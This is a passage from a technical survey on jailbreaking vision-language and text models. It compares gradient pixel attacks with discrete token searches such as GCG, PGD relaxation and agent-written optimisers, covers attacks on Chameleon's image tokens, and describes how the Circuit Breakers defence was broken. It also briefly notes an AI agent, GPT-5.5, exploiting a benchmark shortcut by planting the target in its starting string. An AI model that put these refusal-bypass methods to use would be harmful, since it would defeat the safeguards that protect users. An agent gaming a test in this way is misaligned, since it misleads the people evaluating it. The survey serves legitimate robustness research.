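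Guan and colleagues ran their attack for 50,000 iterations, compared with 5,000 for Qi and colleagues' gradient attack. On MiniGPT-4 it took 55 hours instead of 9, but used half the memory because it doesn't store the data needed for a backward pass. (One passage in the paper gives 5 hours instead of 55, presumably a misprint, since the attack took seven to eight times as long as the gradient attack on the other two models.) With no limit on the pixel changes, it succeeded on 60% to 90% of requests, depending on the category of harm. Each figure was within four percentage points of Qi and colleagues' result.

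That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison probably mixes two judges. GPT-4o judged the new replies, while Qi and colleagues judged theirs by hand. Guan and colleagues probably took their no-attack figures from Qi and colleagues, since the two sets are identical to the decimal. The automatic toxicity test allows a cleaner comparison, because both groups used the same prompts and the same classifier on MiniGPT-4. On that test, an image with no limit on pixel changes scored 54.1% when made without gradients and 66.0% when made with them, while the 32-token attack scored 54.8%. The pixel attack without gradients was therefore no better than the token attack with them.

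Other results make it unclear how much the optimisation contributed. The loss fluctuated within a band instead of falling steadily. In a follow-up with a smaller h, the toxicity rate was 39.7% after 5,000 iterations, 54.0% after 10,000, 36.0% after 30,000 and 47.2% after 40,000. Pictures optimised on MiniGPT-4, on InstructBLIP (another model built on Vicuna) and on LLaVA all raised LLaVA's toxicity rate to between 61.4% and 61.6%, although an attack that exploits one model's particular slopes should work best on that model. This suggests that something common to all these pictures, such as heavy noise, caused much of the increase. A test with unoptimised noise of the same strength would settle this, but the paper compares the optimised pictures with clean ones.

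If the effect does come from optimisation, it refines the continuity explanation. The pixel attacker does not need an exact gradient, only a loss that changes smoothly when the pixels change slightly. Measuring the loss at two nearby points gives the slope between them, which carries a little information about every pixel at once. A text attacker can also work without gradients by testing random token swaps, as Wang and colleagues did with their version of GCG, but each test gives information about only one swap.

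Guan and colleagues call their attack black-box, which usually means that the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. But the attack needs the probability that the model assigns to the target sentences, which a chat service that returns only text doesn't provide.

### Comparisons on newer models

No published test appears to compare white-box pixel and token attacks, with the same objective, on the same 2025 or 2026 vision-language model. The evidence for the gap comes from models built on LLaMA, Vicuna and LLaMA-2, apart from a comparison on Chameleon, a 2024 model that turns pictures into discrete tokens. More recent work only partly substitutes for such a test.

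*DIVA* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a white-box pixel attack on models that write a reply by repeatedly filling in masked tokens, instead of writing from left to right. It succeeded 58.8%, 67.7% and 69.1% of the time on three of these models, compared with 56.0%, 61.1% and 53.7% for the best rival attack on each. These margins do not measure the difference between pictures and text, because DIVA also rewrites the request and places harmful words and images in the picture before it optimises the pixels. Song and colleagues also describe the two rival attacks inconsistently, as text-only methods in one place and visual ones in another.

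Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, compared how well GCG and pixel attacks transfer to newer models. They optimised the GCG strings on Mistral-7B, a text-only model, and the pictures on LLaVA-1.5, then tried both on five other models with 100 harmful requests. FORCE is their own version of projected gradient descent, meant to keep the picture from relying on quirks of the model it was made on. The table gives success rates in percent.

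| Target model | GCG | Ordinary pixel attack | FORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (built on Mistral) | 74 | 61 | 69 |
| InstructBLIP (built on Vicuna) | 53 | 84 | 92 |
| Idefics3 (built on Llama 3) | 34 | 53 | 64 |
| Llama-3.2 Vision | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5 | 5 | 11 |

Each attack did best on the target that shares a language model with its source (LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna). The comparison also depends on the number of attempts. The pixel attacker could try 100 pictures on each request, but Lin and colleagues do not report how many strings GCG could try. With one picture per request, the ordinary pixel attack succeeded on 26%, 53%, 36%, 1% and 1% of requests to the five models. If GCG also had only one attempt per request, it matched the pixel attack on InstructBLIP, trailed it by two percentage points on Idefics3 and beat it on the other three.

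Text attacks may even be easier than pixel attacks when the attacker lacks the target's weights. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) used GCG to optimise strings against two vision-language models at a time, using text-only inputs, and then tested them on 14 others. The strings succeeded on up to 100% of requests to some of these models and on none to others, and there were signs that they worked better when the language model was the same. Two earlier studies had found that optimised pictures hardly transfer between models of this type. The proposed reason is that all the models receive the same text, while a picture disturbs each language model's internal vectors, which are arranged differently from model to model. The advantage of pixel attacks in the older experiments thus depends on having the target's weights.

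Tests on the newest commercial models compare text with pictures that carry the same meaning, without optimising any pixels. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) reports success rates for GCG prompts entered as text and as an image of that text. With the image, the rate fell from 76.4% to 4.9% on GPT-4o and from 59.4% to 11.4% on Claude, but only from 95.6% to 74.7% on Mistral, and it barely changed on Qwen3-VL (71.6% and 72.9%). *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) finds a similar split between models. Attacks that hide the request in an analogy succeeded on GPT-5.2 24.5% of the time as text and 13.2% as pictures, while two Qwen3-VL models were much easier to mislead when the replaced words appeared in a picture.

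Some of this apparent robustness disappears when the attacker gets more attempts. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026), attackers hid commands in documents, either as text or as an image. On Qwen3-VL-8B, with one attempt, a command to append something to the output worked 37 percentage points less often as an image than as text. With eight attempts, the gap was 3 points. GPT-5-nano was harder to attack through images than through text for every type of command and every number of attempts.

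## Whether better token search closes the gap

The token attacks that were less successful than image attacks in 2023 used search methods that researchers have since greatly improved. Aligned models may have resisted text attacks, or the searches may have missed strings that would have worked. If the searches missed such strings, better ones should succeed against the same models, with no change to the vocabulary or training.

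### Tests with a known solution

Carlini and colleagues had tested the searches on GPT-2 puzzles with known answers. They built the puzzles by brute force, putting up to a million different short token sequences in front of passages from Wikipedia. They kept the passages that nearly always led to the same next token, and made the least likely alternative the target. They fixed the target's probability at one in a million, and varied how many tokens the attacker could choose (2, 5, 10 or 20) and how long the target was. An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the target, even if brute force had found a different one.

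The table gives the percentage of cases that each attack solved, first with as many tokens as the known solution and then with more.

| Tokens allowed, compared with the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 times as many | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 times as many | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| 10 times as many | 30.6 | 9.5 |

Random guessing should solve one of these cases after about a million tries, so they aren't hard in an absolute sense. Adding tokens also multiplies the number of strings that could work, but ten times as many tokens raised ARCA's score less than threefold. This suggests that ARCA was limited by its search method rather than by the number of tokens.

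An attack that scores well on the test could still miss some strings that break an aligned model. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat the test as a minimum that an attack should pass before anyone takes its failures as evidence that a model is robust.

### The conjecture and its outcome

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that stronger token search would break aligned text models. About a month later, Zou and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, published GCG, a token search method that drew harmful replies from Vicuna on 99 of 100 requests. Schwinn and colleagues cite it as the outcome of the conjecture.

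GCG's 99% isn't directly comparable with ARCA's 8% on Vicuna, because GCG's tokens followed a harmful request the model only had to answer, while ARCA had to draw a toxic phrase out of a harmless conversation. AutoPrompt is a fairer comparison because it attacked Vicuna with the same target strings and the same number of forward passes. GCG produced the exact string in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. Since the model was the same, the difference came from the search.

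### Relaxing the tokens and rounding back

In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed for token search by adapting the method that pixel attackers use. As in *GhostPrompt*, each position in the string holds a weighted mixture of tokens, so one gradient can adjust the whole string at once. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

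After a gradient step the weights usually break these rules, so the attack projects them back. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and one position holds the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A step changes them to 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1. The projection subtracts 0.15 from each and sets anything negative to zero, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the third token drops out of the mixture. A second projection concentrates the weights when they are spread too evenly.

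The attack then has to get back to real text, so in every round it takes the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the resulting string and records the loss. At the end it returns the best of these strings.

Rounding discards the rest of each mixture, a quarter of the weight in this example, which can raise the loss. For one request to Falcon-7B-Instruct, the projections reduced the number of tokens with any weight from about 65,000 to about 10 per position. But 10 choices at each of 20 positions still allow about 10²⁰ strings, and each round tries only one. Geisler and colleagues found that many rounds could pass without a better string, and concluded that real prompts are much harder to find than relaxed ones.

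Geisler and colleagues' attack still succeeded on 87% of requests to Vicuna with 60 seconds per request, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. It also matched GCG's results with up to ten times less computation. The four-point lead over GCG could be due to chance, since the test used only 100 requests. The timing also slightly favours the new method, because they attacked 25 requests in parallel and divided the time among them, and limited memory forced them to give GCG fewer candidates per round than it normally uses.

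GBDA also relaxes tokens, so relaxation alone doesn't explain the improvement. GBDA draws random samples that each look nearly like a single token, but nothing pushes the underlying weights toward a single token. In the new attack, the projection itself removes tokens. Removing the second projection and the option to vary the string's length raised the average loss only from 0.078 to 0.092, a difference about the size of the experiment's margin of error.

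### Starting from a weaker model

Wang and colleagues, who had found that token gradients rank replacements barely better than chance, left the tokens discrete and used the continuity of the model's weights instead. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, saving copies that ranged from fully aligned to very compliant. They then attacked the copies in reverse order, starting with the most compliant. A string that breaks that copy is easy to find, and it becomes the starting point for attacking the next, slightly stronger copy, and so on back to the original model. They call this functional homotopy, after a general technique for solving a hard problem through a series of easier ones.

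At each stage the search replaced tokens at random. On 200 harmful requests to Llama-2, random replacement alone succeeded 37.5% of the time after 1,000 rounds. With the chain of weaker models, it succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% for GCG. On Llama-3 the chain reached 76.5% and GCG 59.0%. The chain pulled ahead late on Llama-3, where the two were almost level after 500 rounds (46.0% and 44.5%).

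Nearly every request to Llama-2 therefore had a short string that overcame the refusal, including the third or so that GCG had missed. The method requires enough access to retrain the model. Retraining takes extra time and storage, although the same set of retrained copies worked for all the requests.

### Token search in 2026

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 token optimisers on four open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B), using 15 harmful requests with three random starts each and the same compute limit for every method. It ranked the methods by the lowest loss each one reached. GCG, which broke Vicuna in 2023, had an average rank of about 4.5. PAL, which samples its candidates slightly differently, ranked about 3, a statistically significant lead. A version of PAL that replaced the gradient with random numbers ranked about 5, so the gradient still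 helps, but a good search without one does as well as GCG.

The relaxation methods in the comparison, GBDA and PEZ, did worse than most of the others. The benchmark didn't include the newer relaxation attacks, such as ADC, which spreads the weight over many tokens at first and concentrates it as the search goes on. ADC underlies the strongest optimisers in *Claudini*, including the best one by Claude Opus 4.6. For that project, AI agents wrote, tested and revised token-search algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 published methods. A variant based on the method of Geisler and colleagues did much worse on the same task (a loss of 8.66, compared with 0.54 for an early ADC variant), but the agent tried only one version of it.

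The task was a modern known-solution test in which the attacker had 15 tokens to make a model produce 10 tokens drawn at random. A solution should exist because the input is longer than the output, so it could contain the target and ask the model to repeat it. One agent, GPT-5.5, exploited this by putting the target into the starting string. The main comparison excludes this shortcut because it isn't a better search, but the loss it reached shows how good a solution was available.

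The table gives the losses on new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B. They appear to be averages per token, since variants that failed completely had losses of about 12, roughly what random guessing over this model's vocabulary would give. The last column shows each loss as a typical probability per target token.

| Method | Loss | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest published method, original settings | 4.02 | 2% |
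| Same method after automated tuning | 2.45 | 9% |
| Best search by GPT-5.5, without the shortcut | 2.10 | 12% |
| Best search by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 77% |
| Best search by Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 79% |
| Target placed in the starting string | 0.04 | 96% |

In 2026, published methods still missed solutions that demonstrably existed, as ARCA and GBDA had in 2023. The agents made up most of this shortfall by recombining and tuning known techniques, with few new ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best training loss of 0.12 when it started with the whole library, and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone.

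The new algorithms also worked on realistic targets. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model trained to ignore commands hidden in the documents it reads. The agents had developed the algorithms on other models with random targets, but the best ones made Meta-SecAlign-70B produce a harmless target word in all 50 test cases. The best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded in 82%. In a separate run, agents attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels requests as safe or unsafe. Their best attack succeeded on 80% of 40 new harmful requests, up from 47.5%.

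The text attack by Lian and colleagues, which accepts any reply with the right meaning, succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama-2 70B, compared with 52% for GCG, the best earlier result. With 15 seconds per request, their attack succeeded 95.8% of the time on Vicuna 7B, compared with 43.9% for GCG. Their average of 99.71% over 26 models is harder to interpret because a few of those models barely refuse. Zephyr 7B, which has no safety training, complied with 84.5% of the requests when the researchers simply asked.

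### The remaining difference in cost

Attacks with high success rates can differ greatly in how much computation they need. Ben-Tov and Sharif allowed each search 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, about as many as one original GCG run uses on these models. Running 500 rounds of GCG against Gemma-3-12B took them about 60 minutes on one graphics processor. An older program took about 149 minutes to run the same algorithm, so operations are a better measure of computation than time.

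A pixel attack on a model of that size should need far fewer operations. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two operations per weight for each input position, and a forward and backward pass together take about three times that. For a model with 12 billion weights and an input of 300 positions, 500 gradient steps take about 10¹⁶ operations, a thirtieth of the GCG budget. The 5,000 steps that Qi and colleagues used would take about a third of it. These rough estimates leave out the image encoder, but they suggest that text attacks still take more computation than pixel attacks, even where the success rates are equal.

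The methods of Lian and colleagues and of Geisler and colleagues would narrow the gap between text and pixel attacks. It is unclear by how much, because both groups report speed in seconds on older models, and better pixel attacks may also need fewer steps.

### Where token search still falls short

Token search remains unreliable from one run to the next. *ADAPT* (2026) studies GCG on the different task of finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. The gradient estimates were too low for many good candidates and too high for many poor ones. Runs from the same starting prompt often got stuck in different places. Prompts written by a language model were consistently better starting points than random tokens. By contrast, when Mądry and colleagues restarted pixel attacks from many random points, nearly all the runs ended at about the same loss.

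*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares real tokens with unrestricted vectors under the same objective, which was to push a model's internal activations towards a target associated with German output. The experiment first used a GCG-style search to find 20 tokens, then replaced them with 20 unrestricted vectors and optimised those for 150 steps. The vectors succeeded on 29 of 30 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 28 of 30 for Qwen3-1.7B, and the paper concludes that the discrete search had limited the method. With a target twice as strong, the vectors' success on Qwen3-1.7B fell to 21 of 30, largely because the model returned empty replies.

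The evidence doesn't show whether any 20 tokens work as well as those vectors. A free vector can take values that no token or mixture of tokens can, so its success doesn't mean that the token search missed anything. The random-target task in *Claudini* is more informative on this point because it has a known solution.

Some apparent failures of search come from the objective. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that targeting the stock agreeing opening limited attacks on Gemma-3-12B. When they kept the same optimiser but replaced that opening with words closer to what the model would naturally say if it complied, median success on new requests rose by more than half.

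Strings found on open models also transfer poorly to the best-defended commercial ones. Lian and colleagues tried several older attacks on GPT-5 and none worked, while their own succeeded 18.67% of the time. They blame part of the shortfall on a separate filter that intercepted harmful replies after the model had begun to write them. These figures aren't direct evidence about the difference between text and pictures, because optimised pictures transfer poorly too.

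People and language models also write effective adversarial text without gradients, so a model that is hard to attack with gradients isn't necessarily robust.

### What a smaller gap can show

If a better search breaks the same model with a string of the same length, the earlier search didn't fail because the model was robust or the input too small. On Llama-2, working strings that GCG had missed turned out to exist for almost every request. This is strong evidence against the idea that a few dozen tokens are too little input to overcome a refusal. The result fits the continuous-input explanation better, because that explanation predicts that a discrete search takes more computation and misses more strings, not that working strings are absent.

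The narrowing gap between pixel and text attacks is consistent with the explanation based on what the model has learned. Better token search has exposed weaknesses in the language model itself, which an image could presumably exploit too.

If a gap remained even with good search, it would be harder to interpret. When researchers can produce a working string by other means, as in the random-target task, the gap is still a failure of search, but otherwise the string may not exist. In tests by Bailey and colleagues, most of the images made LLaVA leak the user's message. GCG never did, and nobody has shown that any 32-token string could. The clearest evidence for a real limit on text would be a search method that succeeds in nearly all cases of similar difficulty where a working string is known to exist, yet still fails where images succeed. The cause would then have to be the limited choice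 of tokens or the small amount of input, and testing longer strings would help tell which.

The best token searches of 2026 come close to solving the random-target cases on some models, but no published test appears to compare them with a pixel attack on the same vision-language model. Weak search probably caused most of the 2023 gap on refusals, but it is unknown how much of the gap in success rates remains.

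## Models that turn pictures into discrete tokens

In most vision-language models, the vectors that the language model receives for a picture can take any value. Some newer models first convert the picture into tokens from a fixed list, much as they do with text. If pixel attacks are easy because the language model's input is continuous, this conversion should make them harder, even though the attacker still changes pixels.

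The main evidence comes from Chameleon, a family of models that Meta trained from scratch on text and images together and released in 2024. According to *MoMa* (2024), which builds on the same design, Chameleon turns a 512 by 512 pixel picture into 1,024 tokens. It chooses each one from 8,192 image tokens, which are part of a 65,536-token vocabulary that also includes the text tokens.

### Vector quantisation

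The method behind this conversion is vector quantisation. An encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, h₁ to h_T. A quantiser then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of vectors e₁ to e_K that stays fixed after training:

$$q_i = \arg\min_{k} \lVert h_i - e_k \rVert$$

The language model receives only the index q_i and looks up an embedding for it, as it would for a word.

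The earlier toy example shows how this affects gradients. Suppose the codebook holds the three tokens A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1), and the loss is the same as before. An encoder output of (0.3, 0.1) is nearest to A, so the loss is 0.72. If a slight change to the pixels moves the output to (0.31, 0.1), the nearest entry is still A and the loss is still 0.72, so the gradient is zero. When the first coordinate passes 0.5, the nearest entry becomes B and the loss drops at once to 0.52.

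The slope of the loss is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundaries. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) calls the quantiser "piecewise constant" for this reason. The gradient at the pixels is the product of the slopes of all the steps between the pixels and the loss, so if one slope is zero, the gradient is zero too. It then gives projected gradient descent no direction in which to move any pixel.

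### Gradients that skip the quantiser

Developers run into the same problem when they train the encoder. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), which introduced this kind of image model, gets around it with the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient at the chosen codebook entry and copies it unchanged to the encoder's output. *DiVeQ* (2025) reviews several later alternatives, which differ in how closely their substitute gradients match the real effect of a change.

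In the toy example, the gradient at A is (−1.2, −1.2). Copying it to the encoder output and taking a step of size 0.2 moves the output from (0.3, 0.1) to (0.54, 0.34), which is nearest to B, and the loss falls to 0.52. But the next step leads to C and the one after that back to B, and the loss never falls below 0.52. The estimator helps an attacker move from one codebook entry to another, but it can't produce values between them.

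Attackers were using the same idea against image classifiers by 2018. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that a brightness of 0.66 on a ten-level scale became six ones followed by four zeros. The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) kept this step when computing the classifier's answer but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The encoding alone gave little protection against this attack. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that the forward pass should keep the real discrete step, because otherwise the attacker measures the loss of a different model and the attack may become much weaker. This warning also matters for Chameleon.

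### The attack on Chameleon

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, trained two versions of a small two-layer network, called a tokenizer shortcut, to imitate Chameleon's quantiser. The embedding shortcut turns each of the 1,024 encoder vectors directly into a vector for the language model, and is trained to make that vector point the same way as the embedding of the correct token. The one-hot shortcut gives a probability to each image token, and the language model receives a mixture of token embeddings weighted by those probabilities, as in the relaxed text attacks.

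Either shortcut lets a gradient run from the reply back to the pixels. Rando and colleagues changed the pixels by signed gradient descent, with no limit on how far the picture could move from its starting point. For each of 80 harmful requests, they optimised one picture to make the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request. For comparison, they ran GCG on the same requests with 20 text tokens. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew a harmful reply, according to automated judges.

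| Attack | Shortcut in place | Real quantiser |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | n/a | 2.5 |
| Picture, embedding shortcut | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Picture, one-hot shortcut | 71.3 | 47.5 |
| GCG, 20 text tokens | n/a | 63.8 |

The paper mainly compares success rates of about 71% for image attacks and 63.8% for GCG. With 80 requests, that is 57 successes against 51, a difference of about one standard error. The two attacks also targeted different models. GCG attacked Chameleon as Meta released it, because text never passes through the image quantiser. The image attacks targeted a version of Chameleon with an ordinary adapter in place of the quantiser, which lets continuous vectors into the language model.

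On the real model the order reverses. The best pictures succeeded on 38 requests, 13 fewer than GCG, and those made with the embedding shortcut never succeeded. An embedding shortcut can output vectors that match no image token, and the attack apparently depended on them. The real quantiser replaces these vectors with tokens, so the attack fails, just as embedding attacks on text-only models failed after rounding. The one-hot shortcut outputs only mixtures of real tokens, so rounding weakens the attack less.

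The 47.5% could overestimate or underestimate how vulnerable Chameleon is. Rando and colleagues tried six values of a setting that controls how evenly the one-hot shortcut spreads its probabilities. Success with the real quantiser ranged from 0% to 47.5%, and they reported the best value as their main result. But they optimised with the shortcut in the forward pass, against the advice from the earlier work on classifiers, and restored the quantiser only for the final test. An attack that kept the quantiser throughout might do better. Bhagwatkar and colleagues kept it when they attacked a different model with discrete image tokens, using the straight-through estimator, and made the model write captions they chose.

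Input size does not easily explain this result. A Chameleon picture has 8,192 possible tokens at each position, so it carries 13 bits per position and about 13,300 bits in total. (Rando and colleagues describe 16,384 possible image tokens, which would add one bit per position.) GCG's 20 text tokens carry about 316 bits. The picture attacker controlled roughly 42 times as many bits but broke fewer refusals on the real model. This fits the earlier estimate that a few dozen text tokens hold enough information to override a refusal.

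### The cost of the two attacks

Rando and colleagues also compared how much computation the attacks use, counting one unit per token in a forward pass and three per token in a backward pass. They reported that both the picture attack and GCG needed around 100 steps to succeed. The picture attack therefore uses about 100 × 1,024 × (1 + 3), or roughly 400,000 units. They put GCG at 1,060,000 units, about 2.7 times as many. The picture has 1,024 tokens and the GCG string only 20, so the picture attack uses about 390 units per token and GCG about 53,000, a ratio of about 136.

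The paper counts 20,000 token operations for GCG's backward passes, but 100 steps of 20 tokens make 2,000, which lowers the total slightly, to about 1,030,000 units. If the picture's total is also left unrounded, GCG takes 2.5 times as much computation overall and 129 times as much per token.

The per-token ratio of about 129 comes from the compute each attack uses per step. If a forward pass takes one unit and a backward pass three, GCG's 512 trial forward passes and one backward pass take 515 units per token, while the picture attack's single forward and backward pass take 4. The ratio measures how much more compute it takes to improve an input by testing candidates than by following a gradient, whatever the input's length. The explanation from continuity predicts this difference. The ratio doesn't mean that a picture is 129 times as useful to an attacker, since overriding a refusal doesn't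 take 1,024 tokens.

Rando and colleagues ran the picture attack for 500 steps and GCG for 200. By this count, both used about 2.05 million units of computation, so the table compares their success rates at a nearly equal amount of computation. But the count leaves out the harmful request and the target opening, which the model has to process in every pass. If they took up 30 tokens, each GCG step would take about six times as much computation as a picture step. The count also leaves out the image encoder and the training of the shortcut, so it understates the computation the picture attack used, though attackers need to train the shortcut only once.

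GCG was not at full strength in this comparison either. It ran for 200 steps, 40% of the usual number, and later token searches do better with the same computation.

### A defence trained only on text

Rando and colleagues then tested whether a defence that had seen only text would stop the pictures. They used Circuit Breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed to disrupt the model's internal state as it produces harmful text, instead of teaching it to recognise attacks. Training minimises two quantities:

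$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\left(0, \cos(r(x_s), r'(x_s))\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert r(x_r) - r'(x_r) \rVert_2$$

Here r(x) stands for the original model's activations on a text x, and r′(x) for those of the model in training. The texts x_s are harmful, mostly replies without the requests that led to them, and the texts x_r are ordinary conversations. The first loss pushes the activations on harmful text until they are perpendicular to the original model's. The second keeps the activations on ordinary conversations close to the original model's. If the defence works, a model that has been tricked into starting a harmful reply can't continue it coherently and often produces gibberish.

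With this defence on Chameleon, pictures made with the one-hot shortcut succeeded on none of the 80 requests and those made with the embedding shortcut on 3.8%. GCG succeeded on 10.0%, although the defence had been trained on text. Rando and colleagues measured the picture results with the shortcuts in place, so these rates were low despite the attacker's continuous access to the language model. They excluded replies full of special characters, which the judges sometimes mistook for successes. A picture optimised on 20 other requests did somewhat better, succeeding on 10.0%, compared with 1.3% for a GCG string made the same way.

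A simpler defence, a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity, might have caught GCG but not the attack pictures. Perplexity measures how improbable the model finds a prompt, and Chameleon can compute it for pictures because it predicts image tokens just as it predicts words. GCG strings raised the average perplexity per token, while the attack pictures lowered it slightly compared with harmless pictures.

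### One representation of harm for both channels

The Circuit Breakers result suggests that pictures and text lead to harmful replies through the same internal states, so blocking those states for one kind of input also blocks them for the other. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) found something similar with a different method, using only text to train vision-language models to unlearn harmful replies. Attack success fell below 8% both for text attacks and for attacks that combined text with pictures, and adding image data to the training didn't help further.

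But in the Chameleon test the harmful request was always typed, and the picture only helped keep the model from refusing it. The defence also acts mainly on the reply, which is text whatever the attacker does to the picture. The result is good evidence that harmful *replies* share a representation, but it doesn't show whether the model represents harm in a picture the same way it represents harm in a sentence.

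Results are more mixed when the harm is in the picture. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed a "refusal direction" from text alone by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests it accepted from its average on harmful requests it refused. Amplifying this direction made three vision-language models refuse to caption unsafe pictures more often than safe ones at most layers, so the text direction carries over to pictures. But it also picks up something unrelated to harm, because the activations for both kinds of picture already pointed towards refusal. At one layer of Gemma 3, the steered model refused 96.4% of safe pictures. Subtracting the average activation for plain coloured images separated safe and unsafe pictures much better.

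Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for the neurons that cause refusals in ten vision-language models. With text, they found 88 per model on average, less than 0.01% of the total, and disabling them cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. With harmful pictures and a neutral question, they found at most nine per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect. About five directions in the models' activations captured text safety, while visual safety needed at least 50. On Chameleon, the method that finds a refusal direction from text failed when Rando and colleagues applied it to image inputs.

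These findings fit the Circuit Breakers result if the models have one strong mechanism for handling harm, which they learned from text and which pictures only partly trigger. A defence that strengthens this mechanism would stop an attack picture paired with a typed request, but could still miss harm that appears only in the picture.

### Later tests of the defence

The low success rates against Circuit Breakers may be due more to weak attacks than to a strong defence. In the original tests by Zou, Phan and colleagues, an attack on the input embeddings succeeded on 15.7% of requests to a defended Mistral model and 9.6% of requests to a defended Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that these rates were too low, since an attacker who can set the embeddings freely should nearly always succeed. They changed the optimiser and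 the starting point, and success rose to 57.2% and 51.7% respectively. When they also sampled 20 replies during each attack and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful, the rate reached 100% on both models.

Text attacks also caught up. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers.

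The original paper's test on LLaVA doesn't settle the matter for images, because the defended model's training had included image data. Zou, Phan and colleagues attacked that model with projected gradient descent, and it complied 84% less than the undefended model. No published test appears to have tried a stronger pixel attack on a model defended with text alone. The language model inside the defended Chameleon probably has the same weakness as the defended Mistral and Llama-3, but an attacker who must work through pixels has less control over the input vectors than Schwinn and Geisler had. The finding that the defence carries over from text to pictures still holds for the attacks that Rando and colleagues ran, because those attacks used the same kind of objective for both.

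### What a fully discrete image channel would be

Chameleon only partly tests the continuity explanation. Its language model receives discrete tokens, but the pixels and the encoder that processes them before the quantiser are still continuous. An attacker can therefore push the encoder's output across a boundary between tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did this without the codebook or the language model, and their small pixel changes altered nearly all of a picture's tokens. The quantiser removes the exact gradient, but a good substitute recovers much of it.

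In a fully discrete channel, nothing between the attacker's choice and the language model could change by small amounts. In the simplest version, the attacker would submit 1,024 image tokens directly, without a picture. Each token would be one of 8,192 unordered options, so the attacker would have to search by testing swaps, as GCG does with text tokens.

Letting an attacker pick the image tokens directly would be a useful experiment. Every picture corresponds to some sequence of tokens, so this attacker could submit anything that a pixel attacker can, along with sequences that no picture produces. If the token attacker still did worse on the same Chameleon model with the same amount of computation, the cause could only be the search, which would strongly support the continuity explanation. If the token attacker did equally well, continuity would matter little. Giving GCG 1,024 *text* tokens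 would show whether image tokens have an advantage of their own, perhaps because the model learned to refuse from text. Rando and colleagues ran neither test.

The nearest published case comes from speech. SpeechGPT, a model that accepts spoken questions, converts sound into discrete units before passing them to its language model. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, added extra speech tokens to recordings of 60 forbidden questions and improved those tokens by trying substitutions, using the model's loss but no gradients. They then created audio that the model converts into those tokens. The audio attack in *AdvWave* (2024) uses the same two stages.

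The attack by Ma and colleagues succeeded on 89% of the questions on average, compared with 23% when they simply spoke the question. An attacker can therefore break a discrete channel other than text without gradients. SpeechGPT was an easy target, though, since wrapping the question in a spoken fictional story worked 75% of the time. Ma and colleagues also didn't attack the same model through typed text or, using gradients, through the continuous waveform, so their result doesn't show how hard its speech tokens are to search compared with words or sound.

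## Retraining the model while its input stays continuous

Converting pictures into tokens changes the input the attacker can manipulate. The reverse experiment changes only the network's weights, so the attacker can still move every pixel value slightly along an exact gradient. Different training should make pixel attacks harder if they are easy because of what the network has learned, but it should hardly matter if they are easy because the input is continuous.

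### Adversarial training

The usual way to retrain a network against attacks is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a minimax problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding, for fixed weights θ, the change δ within the bound ε that most increases the loss on a picture x with correct label y. The outer part is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even after that change. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent on each training picture. They update the weights on the altered pictures, then attack the updated network again. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *Double Visual Defense* that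 this often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training.

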